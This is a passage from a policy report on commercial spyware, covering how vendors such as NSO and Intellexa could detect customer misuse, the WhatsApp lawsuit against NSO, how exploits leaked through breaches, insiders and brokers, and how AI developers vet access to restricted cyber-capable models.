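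A seller would learn more by asking how the agency is overseen. It could ask whether the judge sees the target's name, who chairs the oversight committee, who appoints the agency's head, and whether the agency will ever have to tell people that it spied on them. A local lawyer could answer most of these questions in a week or two, and in Poland in 2017 the answers would have shown weak oversight. The seller would have to keep asking because the rules can change, as Greece's disclosure rule did during the Predator operation.

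### How much of the use is misuse?

Vendors can reply that the scandals are rare compared with the lawful use of their tools against terrorists and criminal gangs. NSO makes a similar argument when it weighs the risks of its technology against the lives it saves. Abuse may be rare, but outsiders can't check this without knowing how many people the customers targeted and how many of those operations were abusive, and neither number is public.

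Governments and vendors keep the total secret. The European Parliament's inquiry asked national authorities about their purchases and use of spyware and got few or no answers. Vendors and the states that license their exports shared no information about customers. Spending figures are a poor substitute because many governments pay for spyware outside the regular budget, as Poland did through its Justice Fund.

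Known victims are not a representative sample of the people targeted with spyware. Journalists and activists have reason to suspect it and know laboratories, such as Citizen Lab, that will examine their phones. A drug trafficker who suspects the police is unlikely to send his phone to one. DFRLab acknowledges the resulting bias, since lawful operations are less visible by nature and few governments have tried to show what those operations achieve.

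A made-up example shows how large this distortion can be. Suppose an agency targets 1,000 phones, 950 belonging to genuine criminal suspects and 50 to journalists and politicians. Researchers examine 40% of the journalists' and politicians' phones but only 0.2% of the suspects', and detect every infection they look for. They will find 20 improper targets and about two proper ones, so 91% of the known victims will be improper targets when the true share is 5%. If the agency had instead split its targets evenly between the two groups, the researchers would find 200 improper targets and one proper one, so the share would be more than 99%. The share among known victims is similar in both cases, although the true share is ten times higher in the second.

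The bias can also hide abuse. Spyware leaves few or no traces, and most people never have their phones examined, so the number of known victims is a minimum. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether misuse accounts for 1% of operations or half of them.

The Greek list comes closest to an exception, because the authority started from the messages and so wasn't limited to victims who already suspected something and came forward. That is how it found the retired postman. The list was still incomplete, because it covered only texts that went through two message centres in 2021 and missed earlier texts and links sent through apps such as Signal.

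The 27 people on both lists included ministers, journalists, lawyers, a tax inspector, military and police officers and a banker. A few of them could in principle have been proper subjects of an investigation. None of the known victims has learned why they were targeted, and EYP has refused to carry out a ruling on this by Greece's highest administrative court, according to To Vima's *Wiretapping scandal Predator target list comes to light*. The defence that misuse was rare looks very weak for this operation. But the operation may not be typical, since the authority investigated only after the targeting of a party leader and a former minister had become a scandal.

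A low rate of misuse would also be less reassuring than it sounds, because the rate doesn't reflect how serious each case is. Brejza would count as only one target, even if the Polish agencies were also watching hundreds of criminals. Yet the attacks on his phone lasted for six months of an election year, while he was running the opposition's campaign.

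## Could spyware vendors detect misuse and cut customers off?

The attacks on Krzysztof Brejza's phone lasted six months, long enough for NSO Group to have stopped them if it had known about them. NSO maintains that it can't know about such attacks, writing in its 2021 report that it "does not operate Pegasus, has no visibility into its usage". Evidence from WhatsApp's lawsuit has since shown that NSO ran much more of the system than this suggests, but it has not shown that NSO's staff read what customers stole.

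### Where the software and its logs sat

Each agency that bought Pegasus received part of the system and relied on NSO for the rest. The agency's premises housed the dashboard, where operators chose targets and read the results, and the servers that stored the stolen data. NSO ran the servers that sent the attacks and carried the data back. Amnesty International's *Inside Pegasus* (2026) reconstructs this from manuals, slides and testimony that became public through the WhatsApp case. An NSO department called White Services anonymously registered the accounts, domains and servers used in attacks, with a separate set for each customer where possible.

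An operator often needed only a phone number to attack someone. The system identified the phone's type, apps and country, and checked whether the customer's licence covered that country. It then proposed a method of attack for the operator to approve.

NSO could therefore enforce a rule automatically if a computer could check it. Country codes are easy to check, but a phone number doesn't show that its owner is a senator. NSO wrote in 2021 that it hadn't yet determined whether any technical measure could stop customers from targeting vulnerable groups. Pegasus had a component called Abuse Prevention, but it seems to have been meant to help the customer and NSO avoid discovery. It managed limits such as how often an operator could attack the same person.

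An auditor would want the log of who was targeted, when and by whom. According to NSO, the customer's system keeps this log in a form the customer can't alter. NSO may see it only during an investigation, when the contract requires the customer to hand it over. If the customer refuses, NSO says it will suspend the system immediately. Even inside the customer agency, an ordinary analyst saw only the cases assigned to him.

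NSO watched its customers' systems for technical trouble. A support centre monitored security alerts from all of them around the clock, but NSO told customers in a 2018 product description that the staff "cannot view any collected target or operational-related data". Amnesty International infers that the centre must have received some technical data, because it needed to spot failed or exposed infections.

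NSO's 2021 report also suggests that the company had a little visibility into its customers' use of Pegasus. The report puts allegations of misuse at less than 0.5% of the instances in which customers had used Pegasus over three years, and NSO needed at least an estimate of the total number of uses to calculate that figure.

### WhatsApp v. NSO Group

The lawsuit concerns an attack in May 2019 that exploited a flaw in WhatsApp's voice calls. NSO had built a modified version of the app, which it called the WhatsApp Installation Server. This program sent messages through WhatsApp's servers to collect information about the operating system and memory of a target's phone, and then delivered the code that installed Pegasus. The victim didn't have to click on anything. WhatsApp counted about 1,400 target devices and sued in October 2019.

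NSO first argued that it was acting for foreign governments and so shared their immunity from lawsuits. An appeals court rejected this argument, and in January 2023 the Supreme Court declined to intervene (Brackett and Roberts, 2025, *404 Accountability not found*).

NSO's executives then had to testify under oath about what the company did and what its customers did. A former employee of NSO's American affiliate said customers only had to enter a number and press "Install". Yaron Shohat, chief operating officer at the time of the attack, called installation through WhatsApp "a matter for NSO and the system to take care of". Another executive, Ramon Eshkar, testified that NSO obtained the WhatsApp accounts and controlled all the servers that planted Pegasus and delivered the data. WhatsApp's lawyers concluded that the customers' role was "minimal". NSO replied that only its clients operate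 the system and that its employees can't see the intelligence, according to The Record's *Testimony from NSO Group raises questions about its culpability for spyware abuses*.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company can run every server between a target and a customer without reading the data that passes through, if that data is encrypted in transit. The testimony makes it very hard to argue that NSO merely licensed a product and left customers to operate it themselves, but it doesn't prove that NSO's employees knew the targets' names or read their messages.

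In December 2024, Judge Phyllis Hamilton found NSO liable for breaking federal and Californian anti-hacking laws and WhatsApp's terms of service (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order re Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2024). NSO had used WhatsApp's servers to get information that no ordinary user could obtain. The judge inferred intent because NSO redesigned Pegasus to evade detection after WhatsApp fixed the flaw.

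NSO argued that its government clients had collected the information. Hamilton answered that federal law also makes co-conspirators liable, so she didn't have to decide how much of the work NSO did. The ruling is therefore weaker evidence than it might seem about what NSO could see.

NSO also withheld code that could have settled this question. The court had ordered the company to produce code showing everything Pegasus did. NSO offered code from a single server, which only Israeli citizens could view, and only in Israel. As a penalty, Judge Hamilton treated it as established that NSO had deliberately used WhatsApp's Californian servers. A researcher or a victim has little chance of inspecting the code if a federal judge couldn't get a usable copy in a five-year lawsuit.

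In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167.3 million in punitive damages, about 376 times as much. That October Judge Hamilton cut the punitive damages to nine times the compensation. The final judgment was $4,447,190, according to Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025). NSO had charged customers up to $6.8 million each for a one-year licence to use the WhatsApp attacks, which is more than the entire judgment.

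The injunction is probably a greater threat to NSO than the damages. It bars the company from creating WhatsApp accounts or selling technology that interacts with WhatsApp, even through an intermediary, unless WhatsApp agrees. NSO must also delete any code that depends on the platform. The company had warned the judge that such a ban could "force NSO out of business", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

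NSO appealed in November 2025, and in December Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction during the appeal. The appeal was still before the Ninth Circuit in May 2026, when eleven organisations supported WhatsApp in Access Now's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled since.

In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt for breaking the ban. It relied on a statement from one investigator at Meta, WhatsApp's parent company, who attributed 23 new accounts and a series of malicious links to NSO. He cited registration patterns, device information and connections to known NSO servers, but WhatsApp would not give details because NSO could use them to avoid detection. On 16 October Hamilton refused the request, writing that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting its evidence (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold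 spyware maker in contempt*).

NSO may still have breached the injunction. Rijo (2026), in *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts*, stresses that Hamilton found only that WhatsApp hadn't proved a breach by "clear and convincing evidence". Apple had dropped its own case against NSO in September 2024 because it feared exposing security information. The companies best placed to catch a spyware vendor may therefore be unable to prove their case in court without revealing information that would make the next attack harder to detect.

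### What Intellexa's staff could see

There is better evidence that Intellexa's staff could watch Predator customers at work. In December 2025 Inside Story, Haaretz and WAV Research Collective published an investigation based on the company's leaked files. Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025) analyses a training video from mid-2023. In the video, an instructor connects to a customer's Predator system using TeamViewer, an ordinary commercial program for controlling a computer remotely. A list on the screen shows at least ten apparent customers under code names such as Eagle and Falcon. When a colleague asks if this is a test system, the instructor replies that it is a live customer environment.

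The instructor browses the system's logs for half an hour. One entry records a failed attempt to infect a phone in Kazakhstan. It includes the malicious link, the target's internet address and the phone's software versions, but not the phone number. Another window shows the login page of what Amnesty concludes is the dashboard used to choose targets and read their data. A username is already filled in, which suggests someone had logged in from that computer before.

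Nothing in the video indicates that the customer approved the connection. *Sanctioned spyware maker Intellexa had direct access to government espionage victims*, a TechCrunch article, reports a different view from the industry, that customers allow such access for as long as a repair takes and supervise it. Amnesty International also cautions that the video doesn't prove Intellexa could reach every customer at all times. But the company bought seven TeamViewer licences in June 2021, and Amnesty's scans around September 2021 found seven probable Predator customers. The match could be a coincidence, but it is consistent with Intellexa routinely connecting to its customers.

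Tal Dilian had said that his company, Intellexa, didn't know whom its customers targeted. On this evidence, it could have learned a good deal about at least some of those targets. Amnesty describes staff using their access for support and training, with no sign that anyone used it to look for abuse.

Auditing through this kind of remote access would also be dangerous, because an employee who can open the dashboard to check whether journalists were targeted may also be able to read the journalists' messages. A safer design would let an auditor see whom the customer targeted and on what authority, but not the stolen data.

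### Who found the misuse

NSO Group carried out 12 investigations and preliminary reviews of alleged misuse in 2020, and all but one followed reports from external whistleblowers, the media or human rights groups. Seven went no further, because NSO couldn't find enough information or the allegation clearly didn't concern its system. Of the five full investigations, one led NSO to cut off the customer, two led to extra safeguards, and two were still open when NSO published its report.

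NSO deserves credit for the termination. It questioned the customer, reviewed its data, confirmed that the customer had targeted a protected person, and shut off Pegasus. But an audit that begins only after a complaint can cover only misuse that somebody has noticed.

In recent cases, the first warning has often come from Apple or WhatsApp, which can see suspicious activity across millions of phones or accounts and contact the people affected. Some of those people then take their phones to Citizen Lab or Amnesty International for forensic examination. Brackett and Roberts describe this sequence in the discovery of Paragon's spyware on European journalists' phones.

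NSO's precautions made some of this work easier. White Services gave each customer its own accounts and domains, so investigators who found the same account behind attacks on several people could infer that one customer was responsible. In hundreds of cases, Amnesty International has never seen two customers share an attack account or domain. NSO's documents have now confirmed that this separation was deliberate.

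This also means NSO could probably have traced many complaints without asking to see a customer's log. If a victim or a platform supplied the name of the attacking account, NSO should have been able to look up the customer in its registration records. NSO would still have needed the log to learn the stated reason for the attack.

The 2019 attack offers a rough check on NSO's claim that allegations covered less than 0.5% of uses. WhatsApp identified more than 100 human rights defenders and journalists among the roughly 1,400 targets, or at least 7%, according to AFP's *WhatsApp sues Israeli firm NSO over cyberespionage* (2019). Like the Greek list, this sample doesn't depend on victims coming forward, but it covers only one method of infection over a short period, and some customers may account for most of the abuse. The percentages also aren't directly comparable, because NSO counted uses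 and WhatsApp counted devices. Still, a gap that large suggests that NSO received complaints about only a small part of the misuse.

A contractual right to audit was therefore a much weaker safeguard than it appeared. The vendor used it only after somebody else had found a victim, and then had to get the evidence from the agency it suspected. NSO could threaten suspension, but the threat would work only if NSO was willing to carry it out.

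Exposing misuse also carries risks for investigators. NSO tried to use the WhatsApp case to publicise WhatsApp's communications with Citizen Lab, according to Lawfare's *Unpacking WhatsApp’s Legal Triumph Over NSO Group*. Individual victims have had less success in court than technology companies. By September 2025, none of their cases against spyware vendors in the United States or Britain had reached a final resolution, according to Citizen Lab records cited by Brackett and Roberts.

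### Four customers who lost access

Vendors could cut customers off with little technical difficulty. Pegasus can't work for long without NSO, because each phone update may break an exploit, which NSO then has to replace. According to CISO2CISO, WhatsApp's lawyers claimed that NSO had disconnected ten customers for excessive abuse, more than NSO has acknowledged in its published reports. The delays in the four cases below came mainly from finding the misuse and deciding to act.

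| Vendor and customer | Trigger | Delay from first known misuse | Who acted | Did access return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking Team and Ethiopia | Citizen Lab's reports of attacks on journalists abroad | About 9 to 15 months, depending on whose dates are right | Hacking Team | Executives agreed to restore it, but the company says it ended the relationship in 2015 |
| NSO and Saudi Arabia | The murder of Jamal Khashoggi in October 2018 | About six months | NSO | Yes, in 2019 |
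| Paragon and Italy | WhatsApp's warnings to targets in January 2025 | About two months | Paragon, though Italy called the first suspension mutual | No known return |
| Cellebrite and Serbia | Amnesty International's report of December 2024 | About a year | Cellebrite | No known return |

The delays run from the earliest misuse that investigators have identified, so the true ones may be longer.

In Ethiopia, the first known attempts to spy on the journalists date from December 2013. Citizen Lab described them publicly two months later in a first report that named the product and the victims, but Hacking Team did not end its relationship with the customer in response. The company claimed to have suspended the customer in autumn 2014, which is hard to reconcile with emails from March 2015 in which its executives were still debating whether to close the account.

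The Saudi case is the most discouraging. On 1 October 2018, Citizen Lab reported that someone had infected Omar Abdulaziz's phone that June, and it linked the operation to Saudi Arabia. Abdulaziz was a Saudi dissident in Canada who was in contact with Jamal Khashoggi. Saudi agents killed Khashoggi in Istanbul on 2 October. NSO has denied that its technology was involved in the murder, but it cancelled its Saudi contract by the end of the year.

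The New York Times reported in July 2021 that Israel's government then encouraged NSO to keep working with the Saudis, and that the company resumed the business within months. Later that month The Washington Post listed Saudi Arabia among the clients NSO had suspended again. Saudi Arabia, which had been linked to the murder of Jamal Khashoggi, had therefore lost its access, regained it and apparently lost it again in less than three years.

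Paragon acted fastest. WhatsApp disrupted a Paragon operation in December 2024 and, at the end of January 2025, warned roughly 90 people, including Francesco Cancellato, the editor of an Italian news site, and activists who rescued migrants at sea. Within about a week, news reports said that Paragon had cut off its Italian customers. The Italian government first denied this and later described a suspension by mutual agreement.

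An Italian parliamentary committee reported in June that the intelligence services had used Paragon's spyware on the activists with legal authorisation. It found no evidence that they had used it on Cancellato. The committee had inspected the logs, which were stored on the customers' servers. It said the customers could not delete them.

Paragon said it had offered to help find out whether anyone had used its system against Cancellato, and that it ended the contracts because Italy declined. Italian officials objected to letting a foreign company examine their intelligence systems. That is a reasonable worry for any state, but Paragon couldn't conduct an audit without Italy's consent, so the question stayed open. Days later, Citizen Lab confirmed infections on the phones of two other journalists, one of them Cancellato's colleague.

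In February 2024, Serbian police used Cellebrite's equipment to unlock the phone of the journalist Slaviša Milanov, and someone then installed spyware on it. Amnesty International published this and similar cases that December. After reviewing the allegations for about ten weeks, Cellebrite announced in February 2025 that it had stopped the customers concerned from using its products. Amnesty later found that the police had used Cellebrite's tools on a student protester's phone on 25 December, during the review.

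According to The Record, Amnesty found in February 2025 that someone had also used NSO's Pegasus spyware to target two Serbian journalists. It was the third time in two years that Amnesty had documented Pegasus targeting in Serbia. Outsiders can't tell whether NSO ever cut off a customer there, but the first two findings didn't stop the targeting.

### Why vendors were slow to act

Each customer was worth a lot of money. NSO's revenue from the WhatsApp attacks was at least $31 million in 2019, according to a damages expert's testimony reported by The Record. At the top price of $6.8 million, five annual licences would have brought in more than that. A company with so few buyers loses a noticeable share of its revenue when it drops one, and it is negotiating with a government that may also have allies elsewhere.

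The New York Times Magazine reported in 2022 that Israel's defence ministry had let Saudi Arabia's licence for Pegasus lapse in 2020 because of abuse. Without maintenance from NSO, the system stopped working. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman phoned Benjamin Netanyahu, then Israel's prime minister, and Netanyahu's office had the licence restored. Israel wanted Saudi goodwill at the time, having just opened relations with other Gulf states. NSO could have refused to resume service, but only by defying the government that licensed its exports.

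Vendors also had reason to fear a serious investigation, as Hacking Team did when the UN asked about Sudan. An inquiry into one customer can expose the vendor's exploits, its other customers and its part in the attacks. Amnesty International points out that a vendor directly involved in operating spyware could be liable when a customer misuses it. A lawyer might well advise such a company not to look at the logs, because it couldn't claim ignorance after finding a journalist's number there.

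The American ruling makes that advice less attractive. Hamilton held NSO liable for its part in the attacks without finding that it had chosen the targets or read their data. If her decision survives the appeal, a vendor that runs the servers will have only limited protection if it avoids asking who the targets are. American courts have dismissed several victims' cases because the people involved were foreign or the events happened abroad, so victims may still struggle to use the precedent.

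Commercial circumstances probably helped in the two cut-offs that seem to have lasted. Cellebrite sells to thousands of agencies, so losing a few in Serbia cost it little. Paragon advertised itself as the respectable alternative to NSO and hoped to sell to the American government, and a scandal over journalists could have ruined its chances. Perhaps neither company acted purely on principle, but their customers did lose the tools, and in Serbia this happened while the police faced mass protests.

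Even a prompt cut-off can't undo an attack. Serbia's police kept whatever they had already copied. Amnesty International notes that a Pegasus operator could also use stolen passwords and login tokens to keep reading a victim's online accounts after the phone is no longer infected.

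## How did hacking tools reach people nobody had approved?

A vendor can cut off a customer it no longer trusts, but it can't cut off a ransomware gang that found its exploit in a leaked archive. Hacking tools have escaped their vendors' control in four main ways. Outsiders have broken into vendors' networks, and employees have stolen tools from their employers. Spies and criminals have reused exploits that a vendor's customers had already used against other targets. Brokers and foreign subsidiaries have bypassed the rules on who may buy the tools. Theft is leakage and a sale through a broker is diversion, but a reused exploit could be either, because investigators often can't tell how the new user got it.

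### The breach of Hacking Team

On the first weekend of July 2015, the intruders who leaked Hacking Team's emails about Sudan and Ethiopia also published the source code of its spyware and several working exploits. One exploit used a flaw that Adobe had not yet fixed in Flash, then a common browser add-on. The intruders announced the theft themselves by taking over the company's Twitter account, renaming it "Hacked Team" and posting screenshots of the stolen files, according to Trend Micro's *Hackers-for-Hire Hacked, Exploit Kits Get Updated with Leaked Zero-Day*.

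After Hacking Team was hacked in 2015, it told all its customers to stop using its software, according to Schneier's *Hacking Team Is Hacked* (2015). *Surveillance company loses control of flagship spy program* (2015) reports that the company also warned that anyone could deploy its spyware "against any target of their choice". The Independent quoted a company statement that its ability to control who used the technology "has been lost".

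The company had a motive to stress the danger, since that put the blame on the thieves, but criminals did move fast. Within days, they were using the leaked Flash exploit, which Hacking Team had kept for governments, against ordinary computer users. Before Adobe released its fix on 8 July, they had added it to several exploit kits, the packages they use to infect people who visit a website. Trend Micro found one of these kits spreading ransomware.

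Espionage groups also used the leaked material. Darkhotel used a leaked exploit although it wasn't known to have been a Hacking Team client, according to Eye of Riyadh's *Darkhotel cyberespionage group boosts attacks with exploit leaked from Hacking Team*. The Callisto Group reused some of the source code in 2016. Five years after the breach, Kaspersky (2020) found that attackers it couldn't confidently identify had adapted another piece of the code to spy on diplomats and members of non-governmental organisations in Africa, Asia and Europe. Adobe's fix protected any computer that installed it, but nobody could withdraw the source code, which saved later attackers much of the work of writing their own.

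The leaked source code may still have done less damage than the company predicted. In the campaign that Kaspersky found, the attackers reached most victims by cruder means, such as emails with malicious attachments. ESET, a Slovak security company, examined spyware samples that had appeared since the breach and attributed all but one obvious exception to Hacking Team's own developers, who had kept working. ESET's *New traces of Hacking Team in the wild* reports detections of these new samples in 14 countries. Few outsiders took up the full spyware system, perhaps because it needs servers and trained operators, whereas the Flash exploit fitted easily into kits that criminals already had.

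### Insiders at NSO and Trenchant

In 2018 NSO Group nearly lost control of Pegasus. Yechiel Isakov, a senior programmer who had joined the previous year, had access to its source code. On 29 April his managers called him to a hearing because they were considering dismissing him. He then copied the code to an external storage device. He had searched the internet for ways to disable the protections against this on NSO's computers, as Cox reported in *NSO Group Employee Allegedly Stole Company’s Powerful Spyware for Personal Profit*.

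Isakov posed as an outside hacker on the dark web and offered NSO's tools for $50 million in cryptocurrency. The person he approached told NSO, which learned more through that person and then went to the police on 5 June. The police arrested Isakov, who by then had held the code for about three weeks, according to Globes' *Fired employee tried to sell Israeli spy software for $50m*.

NSO later said it had been able to "quickly identify the breach", but according to the indictment, it found out because the would-be buyer told it. A buyer who wanted Pegasus would have kept quiet. Investigators concluded that Isakov hadn't passed the code to anyone. Calcalist's *Former NSO Employee Pleads Guilty to Stealing and Attempting to Sell Spyware* reports that he pleaded guilty and received a five-year sentence under a deal in which prosecutors dropped the charge of endangering national security.

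Peter Williams, the general manager of Trenchant, stole at least eight exploit components from the company between about 2022 and 2025 and sold them to a Russian broker. Trenchant is a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris that develops exploits. It meant the stolen tools only for the US government and selected allies, which is about as strict a customer list as a vendor could have. Williams took them using his access to the company's secure network. He admitted the thefts and sales in the plea described in the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*.

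The department doesn't name the broker, but court documents suggest it was Operation Zero, according to SecurityWeek. The broker advertises that it resells exploits to customers including the Russian government. Williams signed several written contracts with it, which provided for further payments if he supported the tools after the sale, much like the support an approved customer would expect.

A judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison on 24 February 2026. The US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* puts the price at up to $4 million in cryptocurrency and his employer's loss at $35 million. Lawfare reported that he received only about $1.3 million. The US Treasury also sanctioned the broker, according to CyberScoop.

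The department did not explain in either announcement how investigators caught Williams. Trenchant may have known it had a leak, because Williams reportedly blamed one of its developers for leaking exploits for Google's Chrome browser and fired him. If so, Williams was senior enough to make the company suspect somebody else.

The harm is harder to establish. Prosecutors said that attackers had "likely" used the exploits against numerous victims, and that the tools could have given Russia access to millions of devices. But they identified no victim and had an interest in making the crime sound serious. Still, the broker had customers to supply, so the eight components it paid for were presumably used.

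### Exploits that reappear in other hands

Google's researchers have found spyware vendors' exploits in attacks by other groups, a less visible kind of spread. In one case, hackers repeatedly compromised Mongolian government websites between November 2023 and July 2024 and used them to attack visitors' phones. Lecigne (2024), in *State-backed attackers and commercial surveillance vendors repeatedly use the same exploits*, linked the campaign with moderate confidence to APT29, a hacking group backed by the Russian government. The attackers stole login data, including for the Mongolian foreign ministry's email.

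The attackers' iPhone exploit had the same trigger code as one that Intellexa used in September 2023, and the two shared much of their supporting code. Lecigne thinks the same people probably wrote or supplied both. The evidence of a link to NSO is weaker. The attackers' Chrome exploit had a trigger very similar to one that NSO used in May 2024, but the rest of the design was different, and Lecigne concludes that the attackers had adapted NSO's version. They might have worked from a captured sample, without help from NSO or its customers.

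In both cases the attackers used the exploit about two months after the vendor did. Fixes for the flaws were already available by then, so the exploits worked only on devices that hadn't been updated. Google doesn't know how the attackers got either exploit.

The iPhone exploit kit Coruna travelled further. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces it through three unrelated groups in a single year:

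| When in 2025 | Who used it | Against whom |
|---|---|---|
| February | A customer of a surveillance vendor | Selected targets |
| Summer | A suspected Russian espionage group | Some iPhone users in one area who visited hacked Ukrainian websites |
| End of the year | Criminals operating from China | Anyone who opened their fake finance websites on a vulnerable iPhone |

The targeting became less selective each time. The criminals wanted money, and their version searched phones for cryptocurrency wallets and notes containing bank details or recovery phrases. Attackers used the kit to compromise thousands of iPhones (Underhill, 2026, *Coruna iOS Exploit Kit Compromises Thousands of iPhones*). The criminals were also careless, and once deployed a version meant for the kit's developers, which revealed the internal names of all the kit's exploits to Google.

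Google says it is unclear how Coruna spread, but suspects an active market in second-hand exploits. The kit's age makes this plausible. None of its 23 exploits could get into an iPhone running software released after December 2023, so by February 2025 anyone who installed Apple's updates had been safe from the kit for about a year. An old kit is of little use against a minister with an up-to-date phone, but it is still useful to a thief who attacks everyone and needs only a small share of them to have old software.

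Kaspersky's *Coruna* identifies one of the exploits in Coruna as an updated version of one from Operation Triangulation, an espionage campaign that the company discovered on iPhones connected to its own office Wi-Fi. Coruna's other exploits against the core of the phone's operating system share code with that one. Kaspersky therefore believes that Coruna is a later version of the same tools, rather than a collection assembled from different sources.

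Two weeks after its report on Coruna, Google described another iPhone exploit chain that had spread in a similar way. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) reports attacks on people in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine since November 2025. Its users included customers of PARS Defense, a Turkish surveillance vendor, and the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna in Ukraine. That group had DarkSword by December, about a month after Google first saw anyone use it.

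A group that obtains two vendor exploits in a year looks more like a customer with a regular supplier than a lucky thief, although Google hasn't identified a supplier. An update to DarkSword also suggests a supplier. The attackers in Saudi Arabia added it in November 2025, but it didn't account for an iPhone software version released two months earlier. Google infers that somebody may have written the update months before those attackers acquired or used it.

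### Brokers and companies that move

An exploit broker buys exploits from people who find flaws, or from people like Williams who steal them, and sells them to people who want to use them. Some brokers choose their customers, but by their own standards. Operation Zero says it resells to buyers outside NATO, so it would probably refuse the governments that Trenchant approved.

Spyware also reaches its users through companies that a check on the buyer may not cover. DFRLab mapped 435 entities in 42 countries that took part in the spyware market between 1992 and 2023. Only 49 were vendors, and the rest were subsidiaries, suppliers, partner firms, holding companies, investors and individuals. Vendors also moved to places with weaker rules and regularly changed their identities. To restrict Intellexa's purchases in 2023, the US Commerce Department had to list four companies, including one in Ireland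 and one in North Macedonia.

When Israeli export controls restricted its sales to Europe, the Israeli spyware vendor QuaDream set up a subsidiary outside Israel to reach the European market, according to the Atlantic Council. This is good evidence that a vendor could get around its licensing authority, but weaker evidence of harm, because the Atlantic Council names no victims and no buyers who obtained the spyware this way. The European buyers that Israel hadn't approved could have been ordinary police forces.

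A European Parliament inquiry cited by DFRLab concluded that Greece's government had facilitated an export of Predator spyware. Sudan's Rapid Support Forces, a militia reported to have committed war crimes, then abused it. It is hard to see how the militia could have passed a serious check on end users. Italian pressure had helped end Hacking Team's business in Sudan, but another vendor could still supply a Sudanese force with help from another European state.

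Skilled people can also take their knowledge elsewhere, and a software licence does little to control this. DeSombre and colleagues describe how the Emirati company DarkMatter grew out of Project Raven, for which the United Arab Emirates recruited former American intelligence operatives to carry out surveillance. They recommend that governments require more thorough reporting of the jobs people take after leaving sensitive intelligence and cybersecurity posts.

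### What better customer screening could have prevented

Stricter customer checks would have affected these cases very differently, and several of the judgements below depend on facts that investigators don't have.

| Case | Could stricter customer screening have prevented it? | What else might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking Team, 2015 | No | Better security on the company's own network |
| Isakov at NSO, 2018 | No | Removing his access to the code before the dismissal hearing |
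| Williams at Trenchant, 2022–2025 | No | A second person's approval for copying exploits, and a leak inquiry that he didn't control |
| Exploits used in Mongolia, 2023–2024 | Only if a customer passed them on or lost them | Faster installation of updates |
| Coruna, 2025 | Only if a customer passed it on or lost it | A hidden mark in each customer's copy, to trace the source |
| QuaDream's subsidiary | Only if the subsidiary checked its buyers properly | Export rules that follow a company's owners across borders |

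Screening customers might have protected Hacking Team in one indirect way. The intruders published its correspondence and mocked it on its own Twitter account, so they probably wanted to expose the company as well as rob it. A vendor with fewer notorious customers might have attracted less anger, but this is a guess, and its exploits would still have been worth stealing.

For Coruna and the exploits used in Mongolia, the most relevant vetting question is whether a customer can keep the tool secure. A vendor could refuse agencies with poor security, or limit its number of customers so that fewer could lose or resell an exploit. But no customer is completely safe. DeSombre and colleagues point out that the Russian, North Korean and Chinese governments have all reused EternalBlue, an exploit allegedly built by the United States. Even a careful customer puts an exploit at risk by using it, since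 a target or a security company may capture a copy.

DeSombre and colleagues also suggest technical limits, such as making a tool work only in certain countries or only for registered customers. These limits would help prevent an agency from lending its spyware to another, but would be less effective against a thief with the source code, who can usually remove them.

Screening brokers and subsidiaries is difficult because it depends on a seller who may not want to know what it would reveal. DeSombre and colleagues propose "know your vendor" laws, which would require a company to identify all its suppliers and customers before selling to a government. Governments would ban companies that failed to comply. Such a law might have exposed QuaDream's subsidiary if QuaDream wanted government contracts in a country that had one. It would not have exposed Williams, because he was very unlikely to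 declare his contracts with the Russians.

Globes complained in 2018 that Israeli security companies investigate recruits in depth, while high-tech companies can hire almost anyone with very little checking. Stricter screening might have kept Isakov out, though nothing in the indictment suggests that he planned a theft before his job was at risk. It would have been even less likely to stop Williams, who had spent years at Australia's signals intelligence agency before he joined the business that became Trenchant. A background check in 2021 would probably have counted that in his favour.

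## How do AI developers decide who gets restricted models?

OpenAI initially wanted to give its strongest hacking models to as many legitimate defenders as it could verify, while Anthropic picked a few dozen organisations itself. By November 2026, both companies had application forms, several tiers of access, and a small group of customers at the top whom they reviewed more closely.

### From invitations to application forms

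OpenAI opened its programme as a pilot on 5 February 2026, announcing it in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Individuals could verify their identity to get fewer refusals in security work, and a limited set of organisations could get more permissive models by invitation. In April OpenAI wrote that it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

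Anthropic decided centrally which organisations would get Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release generally. It launched the programme, Project Glasswing, on 7 April. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June the company added about 150 more in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations whose code would cause a catastrophe if attackers compromised it. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), for most of the new partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

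That criterion measures how badly a customer needs the model, not how far to trust the customer. It worked well enough because these customers were easy to vet. Apple, for example, plainly has the right to look for security holes in its own software, and its identity is easy to confirm. OpenAI began with similar customers. Nine days after Glasswing started, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 organisations in its own programme, mostly banks and security companies, and five of them were also on Anthropic's list.

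But Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need such capabilities, and no company can hand-pick that many. On 6 October it extended its Cyber Verification Program, which had covered only its less capable models, to the Mythos models. It also began moving Glasswing's members into the programme's top tier.

OpenAI has become more selective about who gets its strongest model. It announced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November and offered it first to a small number of approved customers, because of concern that it could make cyberattacks much more powerful if malicious users had it (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*).

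### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic sets these terms for its three tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorised attack tests, writing exploits | Authorised attack tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
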